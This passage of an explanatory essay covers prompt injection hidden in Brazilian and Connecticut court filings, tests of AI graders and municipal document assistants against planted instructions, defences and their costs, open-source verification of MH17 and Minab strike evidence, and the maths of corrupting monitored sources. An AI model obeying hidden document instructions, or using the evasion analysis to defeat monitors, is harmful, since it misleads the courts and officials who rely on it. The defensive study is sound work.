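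Well-built conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A procurement database stores whatever a company types in the name field as a name, even if it is a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, with the watchdog's instructions first and the document second, and must infer from the text which parts to act on. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this is a learned tendency, so a model sometimes follows a sentence in the document that resembles an instruction.

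The person who checks the result may see nothing wrong. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that most AI systems extract the text stored in a file, which can include text that doesn't appear on the page. Busy reviewers may also read only the model's summary. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, warns in *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it.

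### The Parauapebas petition

In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a worker's claim for about R$842,500 in severance pay, overtime and other payments. The worker's lawyers had hidden text in the petition instructing any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and to leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other orders it received. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the lawyers were most likely targeting an AI tool used by the other side.

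The court's AI system, Galileu, detected the passage when it processed the petition. A regional labour court in southern Brazil developed Galileu, and the labour courts have since adopted it nationally. Galileu alerted the user, gave the technical details and excluded the passage from the text it analysed, according to the developers' statement in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Galileu did not judge the lawyers' conduct or propose a penalty. The judge examined the passage himself before deciding what to do.

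The judge fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of the claim, and reported them to the bar association. The instruction had no effect, because the defendant never filed a defence, but the judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the petition. He did not punish the worker, who had no part in drafting the petition.

One success is little evidence of what share of hidden instructions Galileu catches, and the court that built it has an interest in presenting it well. Sagin, who chairs a state bar association's AI committee, credits the judge with the discovery, though both accounts could be true if the judge confirmed what the alert had shown. He also warns against assuming that Brazilian courts detect hidden text automatically. Judging by public documents, most of their systems relied on human review and logs.

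More cases followed. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection, as Maia reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026).

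### A court that did not use AI

Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, hid instructions in two court filings. The instructions told any AI system reviewing the filings to agree with them. Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual blank space while reading the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026).

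Elliott called the instructions an audit of the court's systems. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes Elliott's argument that only two outcomes were possible: either no AI read the filings and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI read it and the audit succeeded. But a person found the text. Elliott also could have audited the systems without asking for a favourable result, and kept hiding messages after the court warned against it.

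Spader did not believe the explanation. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions could not have affected a ruling, but he still imposed a sanction for the attempt in August 2026. Berman recounts in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) that Spader compared the hidden text to a secret message to the court, which the other side could neither see nor answer. Elliott could have addressed any AI system in visible text, so Spader treated the concealment as evidence of bad intent. He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and let the case continue with paper filings.

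### Which models resisted

Neither case shows how often such instructions work. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, tested this on AI graders. Each model graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10 on a fixed set of criteria. It graded every paper ten times without a planted instruction and ten times in each of six versions with an instruction demanding full marks, for a total of roughly 40,000 grading trials across all models.

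| Model | Effect of the instructions on grades |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero |
| GPT-5.2 | Too small to matter in practice |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mostly small, but over 10 percentage points in some conditions |
| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average |

The first three were among the leading models at the time of the tests, and the grades they gave rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, added almost two marks. If a watchdog used such a model to score documents and investigated only those below a threshold, two extra marks could lift many documents above it.

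The leading models' responses mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of trials. A model that silently ignores an instruction gives the right grade, but the watchdog never learns of the attempted manipulation. Asking directly may help. In a single test by 404 Media, ChatGPT rejected Elliott's motion but mentioned the hidden instruction only when asked.

Wanjura and colleagues used simple instructions, and a party with time and money could prepare better ones. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, so the difference between strong and weak models is more informative than the exact figures.

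### What the defences cost

A watchdog can also add defences around the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) describes an assistant that reads applications for public aid, summarises each file, checks the requirements and proposes a decision to an official. The Spanish researchers built it using the rules of three real municipal schemes but did not put it into service. Their attacker was an ordinary applicant who could influence the system only through the application.

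They tested lighter versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and Mistral in five set-ups. One had no defence, and the others used these:

- Marking inserts symbols throughout the applicant's text to remind the model that it comes from outside.
- Delimiting puts the applicant's text in a separate, labelled part of the input and tells the model which instructions have priority.
- A guardrail screens the applicant's text for apparent instructions before the model reads it. The one in this study was a simple program, not another AI model.
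- The last set-up combined all three.

Each set-up faced 600 attacks, 3,000 in total, and processed 200 honest applications.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Honest files handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.8% | 80.5% |
| Marking | 11.5% | 59.0% |
| Delimiting | 10.8% | 78.0% |
| Guardrail | 5.3% | 80.5% |
| All three combined | 2.3% | 59.0% |

An honest file counted as correct only if the assistant got the proposed decision, every criterion and every required document right, so even the undefended system failed on one in five. The guardrail removed two-thirds of the successful attacks without measurably reducing accuracy on honest files. Marking alone and the combination both scored 59.0%, so marking seems to account for all of the combination's loss of accuracy. A combination without marking might keep much of the protection, but the researchers did not test one.

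The best choice depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications contain a hidden instruction. Moving from the guardrail alone to the full combination would cut the expected number of successful attacks from about 0.5 to 0.2, but it would raise the number of honest files with at least one mistake from about 193 to 406. Unless attacks were common or a single success would be disastrous, the guardrail alone would be better.

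Success rates also varied by model. Averaged over all five set-ups, attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the most resistant model and 15.1% of the time against the least resistant. Cisneros-González and colleagues report these rates without naming the models.

The 2.3% applies only to the researchers' fixed list of attacks. They cite earlier research in which attackers got past defences that had looked effective by adapting to them. An AI judge also helped decide which attacks had succeeded. The researchers chose it over a second candidate because it agreed well with human reviewers and the other agreed poorly.

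Marking and delimiting a document, and training the model to ignore instructions hidden in it, make the model more likely to treat the document as data but don't guarantee it. The guardrail follows fixed rules, but those rules also miss some instructions.

### What a person sees and what the machine reads

Another defence is to compare the text stored in a file with the text a person would see on the page. The CNJ recommended in June 2026 that courts do this in a separate stage before any AI model reads a filing. Only the visible text should go to the model. The system should keep the hidden text, record where it was and why it looked suspicious, and let a person review it.

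This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it can catch hidden falsehoods as well as hidden instructions. *AI Prompt Injections*, an article by the law firm Mintz, cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was false information, such as invented skills, which a filter for instructions alone would have missed.

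The comparison can still fail if the software misreads the page. Innocent files can also contain unseen text, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person needs to review any mismatch. The comparison doesn't detect false statements in the visible text. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest checking figures in a model's summary against the official fields of the application, but they have not tested this.

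The check also has to run on the original file, because an AI summary distorted by a hidden instruction may not contain any hidden text itself. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection* that witnesses and clients may have put material through an AI tool before their lawyers receive it.

### Limiting what the model may decide

Ordinary software can set firm limits on what a model can do. If the model cannot close a case, no instruction in a document can make it close one. A watchdog could let its model add warnings but never remove them. A red flag calculated from the number of bids would then stay in place whatever text the winning bid contained.

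The CNJ also recommends fixed formats for a model's answers. A tool that summarises petitions would fill in fields such as the main facts and the disputed points, preferably with a page reference for each. A separate program would stop any answer that reads like a court ruling and send it to a person. These measures leave less room for manipulation, but a model can still put a slanted summary in the right field. The CNJ therefore considers output filters necessary but insufficient.

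It takes the same view of human review, which can become a formality when there are many cases. Reviewers need page references and warnings about suspicious passages so that they can check the answer without rereading the whole file. It is unclear how far officials would defer to a manipulated summary, because Cisneros-González and colleagues did not include officials in their test and cite mixed evidence from other research.

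### Treating an attempt as evidence

A low success rate offers less protection against a party that files many documents. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 2.3% success rate from the municipal study, a company that hid instructions in 50 filings would have a 69% chance of at least one success. But each attempt also gives the watchdog a chance to find the hidden text. If the watchdog finds 10% of the instructions, it has a 99.5% chance of catching the company at least once. If it relies on the model to mention them unprompted, which happened 1.4% of the time in the Wharton tests, that chance is only about 51%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but copies of the same instruction would tend to succeed or fail together.

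Repeated attempts to hide instructions are therefore risky for the company only if the watchdog keeps the evidence and acts on it. A filter that deletes hidden text without recording it protects the model but destroys the evidence. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, describes the use of hidden prompts as deliberate procedural fraud. A watchdog that finds one attempt also has good reason to re-examine the party's earlier filings.

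Hiding an instruction in a document does not prove that the party did what the watchdog suspects. The Parauapebas court upheld part of the worker's claim despite the hidden instruction. The hidden text also does not show who wrote it, and the author may be a contractor or a rival who had access to the file. Sagin advises lawyers who suspect manipulation to keep the original file without converting it and ask for an expert examination.

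Journalists and researchers cannot fine people or restrict how they file, as courts can, but they can publish the original file so that others can check the finding. 404 Media could check the Connecticut court's account of what Elliott had hidden because its reporters downloaded the filings from the court system's website and found the text themselves.

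## How investigators test evidence from a hostile source

Outsiders could check the hidden text in the Connecticut filings because the originals were public. But a government that releases a satellite picture or a video of an attack may never hand over the original, and it can crop the material or give it the wrong date. Investigators use it anyway, because the party with the most to hide is often the only one with a camera in the right place. They try to reach findings that would hold even if the source wanted to mislead them.

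The United Nations human rights office, OHCHR, set out standards for this work in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022). An open-source investigation relies on publicly or commercially available material such as videos, satellite images and registers. International tribunals had lacked a standard method for handling such evidence, according to Fortuna (2025), in *Berkeley Protocol*. The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. For a single disputed item, the work comes down to seven steps:

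1. Preserve the item.
2. Find the earliest copy.
3. Establish who had access to it and could have changed it.
4. Fix the place and time from physical details.
5. Compare it with independent records.
6. State the rival explanations.
7. Record what would refute the finding.

### Saving posts before they change

On 17 July 2014, at 16:20 local time, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army in the area. At 16:37, an account on the Russian social network VK announced that the "people's army" had shot down an An-26, a military transport plane. The account used the name Strelkov, an alias of the separatist commander Igor Girkin.

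The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020) recounts that someone altered or deleted the posts the same day, once it became clear that the plane was full of civilians. The pro-Russian channel LifeNews had also reported the rebels' claim, but by about six o'clock it was blaming the Ukrainian army. Anyone who started looking that evening without saved copies would have found a very different record.

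Platforms also delete material that breaks their rules, even when it is evidence of a crime. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol* therefore advises investigators to save relevant items early and document the chain of custody, meaning who has held each item since. They can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it, but not that it was genuine to begin with.

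Saving everything creates a backlog for reviewers, and a large archive may expose witnesses if someone steals it. OHCHR prefers collecting items one by one to automated bulk collection, though it accepts that bulk collection is sometimes appropriate. Ordinary software can do the copying. If investigators use AI to sharpen or translate an item, they should keep the result separate from the original, because the tool may add details that were not in it.

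### Tracing an item to its source

The prosecutors concluded from the VK posts only that, within minutes of the crash, people were crediting the separatists with shooting down a plane. The posts showed this whoever had written them. They looked like a confession by Girkin, but he denied writing them when Russian authorities questioned him as a witness, and the account attributed the information to a forum where local people talked with rebels.

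A timestamp can mislead investigators who don't know its time zone. A photograph that appeared to show the missile's smoke trail was on Twitter with a time of 09:23, seven hours before the crash. Someone could have cited this as proof of a staged attack. Bellingcat's *Examining the MH17 Launch Smoke Photographs* (2015) explains that Twitter displayed times in Pacific time by default. Eastern Ukraine was ten hours ahead, so the photograph had gone online at 19:23, three hours after the crash.

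Tracing the picture to its photographer made further checks possible. The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws interviewed him, and two research organisations examined the photographs, according to Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015). The Netherlands Forensic Institute later examined the camera and memory card as well and found no sign of tampering, according to The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). Investigators never identified the source of two other photographs of a smoke trail, so for those they had only the upload date, the files' metadata and what the pictures showed.

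The 2026 audits by Demos and GDI suggest that AI models track sources inconsistently, since some answers named the origin of a claim and others left it out. Neither audit tested models on finding the earliest copy of an item, so a model given that task might do better. An investigator can open the page the model finds, which makes mistakes fairly easy to catch, but an earlier copy may have existed and since disappeared.

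### Finding the place and time

Geolocation means working out where someone took a picture by matching its details with maps, satellite images or other photographs. It can also locate something outside the frame, as the smoke photographs show. One series came from a balcony in the town of Torez. The landscape showed which way the camera was facing, and so the direction of the smoke trail, but not how far away it began. The unknown person's two photographs came from a block of flats in the neighbouring town of Snizhne and showed the trail to the south. On a map, the two lines of sight crossed slightly west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. The Dutch meteorological institute separately checked the time of the Torez series.

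Shadows can also date a picture. If *h* is the height of an upright object and *s* the length of its shadow on level ground, then:

tan(angle of the sun above the horizon) = h / s

If a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The sun passes that height twice on most days when it climbs higher, but the shadow's direction distinguishes morning from afternoon. In mid-morning in late February, the sun over southern Iran rises by roughly 10 degrees an hour, so a measurement error of 3 degrees would shift the estimated time by about 20 minutes. An estimate that precise can separate two air strikes an hour apart, but not five minutes apart.

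An AI model that can interpret pictures may suggest where a photo was taken much faster than a person searching maps. Even if the model is often wrong, its suggestion is useful if an investigator can compare the roofs, roads and hills with a satellite image of the place. The investigator still needs to make this comparison when the model is confident. A forger could add a shop sign in the right language to mislead both the model and a hurried person, but would find it harder to match every building in the background.

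### Russia's satellite pictures of MH17

On 21 July 2014, four days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry presented six satellite pictures at a press conference. Some showed Ukrainian Buk launchers, tracked vehicles that fire large anti-aircraft missiles. According to the ministry, one launcher had stood at a Ukrainian base north of Donetsk on 14 July but was gone on 17 July. Another picture supposedly showed two launchers in a field near Zaroshchenske on the day of the crash, and the last showed the field empty a day later. The pictures implied that Ukraine had moved its launchers into range, shot down the plane and withdrawn.

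#### Disagreement over the pixels

Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) examined two of the pictures in several ways. Metadata showed that someone had processed the picture of the base in Photoshop, but this proves little because the ministry had openly added labels. Error level analysis maps how strongly different parts of a JPEG are compressed, so a pasted-in part may stand out. A cloud in the same picture stood out, and Bellingcat thought it highly likely that someone had added it.

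Jens Kriese, a German expert in image forensics, told *Der Spiegel* that error level analysis was subjective and not entirely scientific. He compared Bellingcat's work to "reading tea leaves" and said nobody could tell from it whether the pictures had been manipulated, according to *Reading tea leaves* (2015), a post on a blog hostile to Bellingcat. *Common Analysis Mistakes*, a guide by the makers of FotoForensics, the tool Bellingcat used, also warns that the method measures compression, which may not answer the user's question. Bellingcat's claim to show "clearly and undoubtedly" that the pictures were altered was too strong for this part of its evidence.

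Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), at the Middlebury Institute in California, repeated the test with Tungstène, professional forensic software with several filters. They found that someone had almost certainly altered or added the cloud on the left of the picture. In the picture from Zaroshchenske, the two launchers resembled the labels more than the ground around them, but the enlarged boxes on the same slide showed launchers with no sign of alteration. Dill and colleagues acknowledged that someone might only have sharpened the vehicles to make them easier to see. They concluded that the pictures were useless as evidence and asked Russia for the originals.

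The argument continued despite better software. *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016) reports that Neal Krawetz, the founder of FotoForensics, described a 2016 report covered by the *New York Times*, apparently this one, as "outright fraud". The experts were also working from small, compressed copies, which left much room for disagreement.

#### Plants and plough marks

A different kind of evidence makes most of this dispute unnecessary. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) describes how the group used readers' donations to buy a commercial satellite image of the Ukrainian base, taken at 11:08 on the day of the crash. Russia's picture was marked 11:32 without a time zone, but in either Ukrainian or Moscow time, the two pictures should have been at most 36 minutes apart. The group also compared a Russian picture of the base dated 14 July,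 another of the area just east of it, and older images on Google Earth.

| Detail | Russian pictures dated 14 or 17 July | Commercial image, 17 July | Older images that match the Russian pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation near the base | Present, with a gap | Cleared | 19 June |
| Worn patches in the grass | Visible | Not visible | 30 May |
| Plough marks in a field | Absent | Visible | 30 May |
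| Parked vehicles | In older positions | Moved | April and May |

The gap in the vegetation did not exist on 30 May, and the vegetation was gone by 2 July, so the Russian picture dated 14 July was taken between those dates. DW reports that Bellingcat dated the picture supposedly taken on 17 July to between 1 and 18 June.

The commercial image also shows the missing launcher still in its yard, but a launcher can drive away in half an hour. Bellingcat argued that this one was probably damaged and that separatists had surrounded the base. The vegetation is still stronger evidence, because cleared plants cannot grow back in 36 minutes.

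Kriese's criticism of error level analysis does not apply to this comparison, which anyone can repeat by buying the same image. The comparison shows that the ministry's pictures were not of the base on the day of the crash, but it doesn't show why the dates were wrong. Bellingcat ruled out an accident because the ministry had insisted, after earlier criticism, that the pictures were "absolutely accurate" in place and time. But an official could have mislabelled the pictures by mistake, and the ministry could then have defended them without checking.

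AI could speed up such comparisons by searching years of satellite images for changes, as it already does for methane plumes. A model that detects plough marks would need its own test, and someone would still have to check the dates of the reference images.

#### Where was the satellite?

Langbroek (2016), a satellite tracker, used orbital data to test the picture of the two launchers near Zaroshchenske. If a picture has an exact time, orbital data can show which satellites were within sight of the place and from what angle. According to a comment on Dill and colleagues' article that quotes the result, the satellite could have photographed the field only at a slant, from somewhere between the northwest and the southwest, but the launchers did not appear to fit that view. Investigators can run this test without access to the original picture, and a forger who pasted in vehicles from another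 photograph could easily overlook it.

The original images could have settled the matter. Russia gave the international investigation team only low-resolution copies, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*. In March 2020, Russian authorities replied that they had not kept the Zaroshchenske images. Promote Ukraine's *The court in the case of the MH17 crash rejects Russia’s version* reports that the stated reason was heavy cloud. This doesn't prove forgery, since states do delete files, but Russia was asking others to rely on pictures that it could no longer support with originals.

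### Testing other explanations for the crash

An investigator who expects a certain answer tends to notice evidence that supports it. OHCHR recommends working with several hypotheses at once and asking colleagues to review the result. The MH17 team examined three main possibilities in parallel: a bomb on board, an attack by a fighter plane and a missile from the ground. It kept investigating the alternatives even after it had strong evidence for a Buk missile.

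The team could test the bomb theory against the wreckage and the cockpit recording. An explosion inside the plane should have left soot on the inside and pushed metal outwards, but investigators found soot on the outside and holes pointing inwards. The cockpit's four microphones had also recorded a very short sound wave just before the recording stopped. Small differences in when it reached each microphone showed that it came from outside the plane, above the left side of the cockpit.

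Russia's explanation changed. In July 2014, its defence ministry mentioned both a Ukrainian fighter and a Ukrainian Buk, and for the next year officials concentrated on the fighter. They turned to the Ukrainian Buk in the second half of 2015, after Dutch accident investigators had provisionally identified a Buk as the cause. Investigators therefore had to test each version separately. The change alone doesn't show bad faith, because people can honestly change their minds in response to new evidence.

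One dispute shows why it helps to decide in advance what would refute a finding. Investigators had taken a piece of metal shaped like part of a bow tie from a crew member's body. Only the newer type of Buk warhead contains pieces of this shape. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, objected that the piece weighed 5.7 grams, whereas an intact one weighs 8.1. But investigators had set off a real warhead in a test, and some pieces weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. The objection would have been serious if every piece had kept nearly all its weight.

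#### What the court held

In November 2022, the Hague District Court found that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, had brought down the plane. It convicted three men, including Girkin, in their absence. The court also found that evidence presented by Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering. It was explaining why it did not consider Almaz-Antey independent and was referring to Russian material in general, so the remark is not a ruling on each satellite picture.

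Almaz-Antey, the missile's manufacturer, calculated that it was launched near Zaroshchenske. The court accepted that a manufacturer knows its own missile and did not reject the work merely because of who owned the company, but it required calculations that others could check. Dutch and Belgian experts found the company's methods opaque and could not reproduce them, so the court gave the result no weight. The same standard would be a good one for an AI watchdog's output when a company with a stake in the result supplies the software.

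The defence proposed that a Ukrainian crew near Zaroshchenske had aimed at an Air India plane and hit MH17 by mistake. The court found this technically impossible because the Air India plane was already far out of range and the launcher's radar would have been pointing away from MH17.

Russia's foreign ministry criticised the court for relying on anonymous testimony. It also complained that the United States had refused to show its satellite images and Ukraine had withheld radar data, according to Sputnik (2022), a Russian state outlet. The complaint about secrecy deserves an answer even though it comes from an interested party. American intelligence had stated in writing that it detected a Buk launch about six kilometres south of Snizhne. A Dutch prosecutor checked the statement against secret sources in the United States and reported that they supported it, but he did not see all the underlying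 data. The court did not list this statement among the evidence that convinced it.

Some of the accused suggested that someone had faked the photographs, videos and intercepted calls. The court considered it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied material so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. AI has since made pictures and voices much faster to fake, so their quick appearance is now weaker evidence that they are genuine, but it has not made it easier to plant metal inside a wreck.

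AI models can quickly list rival explanations, but a list can give a weak theory the same standing as a strong one, as some chatbots did in 2025 with the Pravda network's claims. A watchdog can reduce this problem by requiring its model to list what each explanation predicts and which observation contradicts it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The strike reportedly killed between 165 and 175 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Independent investigators could not visit the site. Iran released much of the footage and had an obvious interest in blaming the United States.

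The first useful evidence came from satellites. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* describes Planet images showing that a clinic and other buildings near the school were also damaged. Three outside experts agreed with the analysis. The pattern of damage suggested a precise attack on the military complex, perhaps based on outdated information about which buildings belonged to it. But the images don't show who carried out the attack.

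#### From a three-second clip to the United States

On 8 March, the semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr circulated a video of a missile hitting a building. Bellingcat shared a three-second clip from it. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school* reports that both Bellingcat and the Associated Press worked out where it was filmed. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) placed the camera in a housing development across the street from the compound and matched details such as the sign at the clinic's entrance. These checks mattered more than Mehr's reputation and would have worked equally well on an anonymous video.

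Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, and compared it with footage of a Tomahawk over Tehran. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. An expert told NPR that the missile did not resemble any known Iranian cruise missile.

The clip shows a Tomahawk striking a Revolutionary Guard facility while smoke already rises from the area of the school, according to The Express Tribune's *New video footage links US missile to girls’ school strike in Iran* (2026). It does not show the school being hit. To conclude that the United States also hit the school, investigators had to assume that the strikes were part of the same attack. That assumption was the weakest part of the argument, because Israel was bombing Iran too.

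Later videos made the sequence clearer. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examined a pair of videos released by Iran's foreign ministry, one of which was filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away and shows at least ten missiles hitting the area. Bellingcat used the position of the sun to identify two waves of strikes and concluded that the first probably hit the school. MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab* (2026) puts the waves roughly an hour apart. Early in March, a munitions expert had described the strikes as simultaneous or nearly so, in a news report reproduced in the Lemkin Institute's *Iran school and nearby military base struck multiple times, satellite image reveals*. The correction is a good example of what OHCHR calls humility, which includes correcting errors publicly.

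The table sets out the main explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The United States attacked the compound and also hit the school | Several precise hits and American weapons | Fits the damage and the Tomahawk |
| A stray Iranian missile hit the school | One impact in the wrong place | Fits poorly with a precise attack on many buildings |
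| Israel hit the school during the same campaign | Israeli weapons, or a separate strike | The Tomahawk alone does not rule this out |
| The video is fake or from another place | Details that don't match the site | Bellingcat, the Associated Press and NPR matched it to the site |

Fragments from the school itself would be a stronger test. Parts of an Israeli or Iranian weapon in the wreckage would count heavily against the first explanation. But Iranian authorities controlled the site and could have added or removed fragments, so investigators would need photographs of the fragments where they were found and a record of who collected them.

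AI detectors would have been little help with the videos, because reposting removes many of the traces they rely on. Investigators could check the videos more reliably by identifying the building and working out the angle of the sun.

#### The official responses

President Trump said that Iran was responsible for the school bombing and that its weapons were very inaccurate. He said so while a military investigation was still under way, and analyses by several news organisations contradicted him (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026). New Lines Magazine separately investigated and rejected the claim that the Revolutionary Guard had bombed the school (*The Bombing of an Iranian School*). US Central Command declined to comment. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that open sources were not the place to determine what had happened, according to GIJN.

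The US military's own investigators reportedly agreed with the journalists. In late March, Bellingcat cited reports by the *New York Times* and Reuters that a preliminary military investigation had found an American strike "likely". In April, GIJN added a note citing reports that the investigation had concluded the United States was responsible. But according to CJR, Hegseth told Congress in May that the matter was still under investigation.

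The military's preliminary finding strongly supports the journalists' conclusion about who was responsible, since a military has little reason to blame itself falsely. But the finding reached the public through news reports, which differ on how certain it was. Several newspapers reporting the same finding should also count as only one confirmation.

The military investigators could answer questions that nobody could answer by analyzing a three-second video clip. Launch records can show where each missile was aimed, and target files can show whether planners knew that the building was a school.

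### Witnesses, documents and visits

In the MH17 case, a separatist fighter whom the court called M58 came closest to describing the launch. He said he heard a tracked vehicle in a field near Pervomaiskyi, then a loud explosion, and saw a missile zigzag upwards. Afterwards he saw a Buk launcher with one missile missing. He also said the fighters' joy turned to horror when they learned the plane was civilian.

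Someone could have sent M58 with a prepared story, or he could have built one from the news. Investigators therefore checked his account of his time with the separatists against public information and details they had never released. A liar who had only studied the news would not have known the unreleased details. This test is useful for any insider's account, but it fails if the person supplying the story has access to the investigation.

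M58 contradicted himself on some points. The court gave little weight to his estimates of times and distances, but accepted his account of the launch and the fighters' reaction, which he had never doubted and was unlikely to forget. The court also had other evidence pointing to the same field. Satellite images showed that a patch of ground there had darkened between 16 and 20 July, and a journalist who visited on 22 July filmed traces of fire.

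Investigators can also test evidence from the internet by visiting the places it shows. Correctiv checked where people had taken pictures of the Buk and followed its route on the ground. A reporter on the spot can see whether a tree blocks a view or ask a shopkeeper when a sign went up. But whoever controls the site may have prepared it. Separatists held the area where MH17 fell, and anyone could have dropped a missile part in a field. The court relied on parts from inside bodies or wedged in the wreckage, which would have been far harder to plant.

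#### Leaks and intercepted calls

Ukraine's security service supplied many of the intercepted telephone calls in the MH17 case, although Ukraine was a party to the war and a possible suspect. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Status of the investigation and position on the progress of the trial* (2020) describes several methods that prosecutors used to test the calls. In one, they compared the calls with records from telephone masts and found that the phones had moved along the same route as the Buk missile launcher in the videos. Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant with lawyers in court, said that the separatists had staged the calls to mislead the enemy. This was reasonable to consider, since fighters who suspect a tap may well lie, but the court rejected it because other evidence showed that the Buk existed and had fired.

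Other leaks in the case were much less convincing. In August 2015, the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published a recording in which two supposed CIA agents planned to destroy MH17. The newspaper's article included comments that the claims were wrong or even impossible. The prosecutors also presented fake documents that Russia had provided, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Hague vs. Russian fakes*. An investigator who receives a leak can ask how the source obtained it, who else had access and whether it contains anything new that can be checked elsewhere. A document that repeats known facts and adds one sensational claim should arouse suspicion, because the known facts may be there to make the claim believable.

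Language models can help investigators find contradictions by transcribing, translating and searching large collections of calls or documents. The models should give a page or time reference for each finding, as in court filings, so that a person can check it. Sending a witness's statement to an outside AI service can expose the witness. Because AI can now clone voices, phone mast records and other details from outside a recording matter more than they did in 2014.

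Some questions remain open even after such work. Correctiv argued that only Russian officers could have given the order to fire, but it inferred this from its claim that the separatists were unable to operate such a complex system. The court could not establish who gave the order or what the crew did.

Witnesses may be afraid to say what they know. On the evening of the crash, a local resident said on Zello, a walkie-talkie app that can save conversations, that many people had seen a missile coming from the Russian side. Another told him never to say anything like that on the air again. OHCHR notes that evidence of sexual violence has similar gaps, because women in some places have less access to smartphones and survivors may use coded language. Software that searches public posts would find few witnesses in either case, even if there were many.

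## Combining independent sources of evidence

The finding that a Buk missile brought down MH17 was based on metal fragments, phone records, satellite images and a witness, and nobody could have falsified them all in one act. An automated monitor can compare several sources in the same way. This makes deception harder, but only if the monitored party has to corrupt each source separately.

### Four sources and one owner

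Suppose a watchdog has four sources on the same event and notices a lie if at least one of them stays accurate. The monitored party has a 50% chance of falsifying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

Now add a 40% chance that the party controls something on which all four sources depend, such as the archive that supplies them. In that case one act corrupts everything. With *n* sources, a chance *q* of falsifying each one separately and a chance *c* of common control:

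chance that all sources fail = c + (1 − c) × q^n

The result is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.0625, or about 44%. Four more sources from the same archive would lower it only to about 40%, because it can never fall below *c*, which is 0.4 here. Halving *c* to 0.2 would lower the result to 25% without any new sources.

Nobody knows *c* exactly, but the watchdog's operators can list who records, transmits, stores and pays for each source. If the same name appears in every list, the sources may provide no more evidence than one source would. Night lights and satellite measurements of pollution were useful evidence against suspected governments because those governments did not run the satellites.

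More sources also produce more false alarms. If each of four checks wrongly flags 2% of honest cases, the chance that at least one flags a given honest case is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%. The table applies this to 1,000 items, of which 10 are real cases, and assumes that each check independently catches half of them.

| Rule for raising an alert | Real cases flagged (of 10) | Honest cases flagged (of 990) | Precision |
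|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5 | 19.8 | 20% |
| Any of four checks | 9.4 | 76.9 | 11% |
| At least two of four checks | 6.9 | 2.3 | 75% |

Requiring two checks to agree works well here, but it lets the party escape detection by defeating three checks instead of four. If the party has a 40% chance of controlling all four, the expected number of real cases flagged under this rule falls from 6.9 to 4.1. The false alarms may not be independent either, since one storm can disturb several instruments.

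### Ships that report their own position

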